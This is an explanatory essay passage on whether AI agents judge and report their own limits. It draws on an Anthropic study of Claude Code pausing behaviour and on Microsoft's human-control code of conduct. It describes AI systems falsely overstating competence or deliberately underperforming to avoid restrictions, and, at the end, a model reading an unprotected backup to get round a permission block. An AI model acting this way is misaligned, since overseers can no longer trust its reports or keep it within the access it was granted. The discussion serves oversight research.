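A system might assess its limits accurately and still report them falsely. It has a reason to overstate its competence if it gains from being allowed to act, and to understate it if a good test result would lead to restrictions or more work. Better self-assessment doesn't prevent false reports, and could help the system choose when to mislead. Calibration doesn't rule them out either, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still hide what she knows.

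Overstated competence is easier to detect than understated competence, because the system eventually fails at tasks it reported it could do. Random audits and outside predictors can detect overstatement without relying on the system's reports. Understatement is harder to detect because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a real one. Testers can show that a system has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but no number of failures proves that it lacks the ability.

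### How often deployed agents stop to ask

In Anthropic's study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company takes this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures don't show how often the agent should have stopped but didn't, and they describe older models than those now in use.

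Claude also classified the reasons for these pauses. The most common were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). In most of these cases the agent lacked information or a decision from the user, and none of the five categories covers tasks beyond the agent's ability. Frequent questions are therefore only weak evidence that an agent knows the limits of its competence. When people interrupted, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that the agent had often carried on when it could have asked.

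Users rely more on the agent's judgement as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. This kind of supervision suits software, where people can test the result. Anthropic notes that it may work less well where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

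On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some form in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the agent's own decision to stop matters most in long and difficult jobs. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and recommends that other developers train their models to do so too.

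Microsoft's draft rules rely less on the model's judgement of its own ability. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is about keeping people in control. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends to use it in developing models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

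If a model is required to stop whenever it lacks permission to open a file, it doesn't need to estimate its chances of success or the value of asking. It does need to recognise a workaround. A model that finds the same data in an unprotected backup may treat reading the backup as ordinary problem-solving, and then it will break the rule without any sign of doubt.
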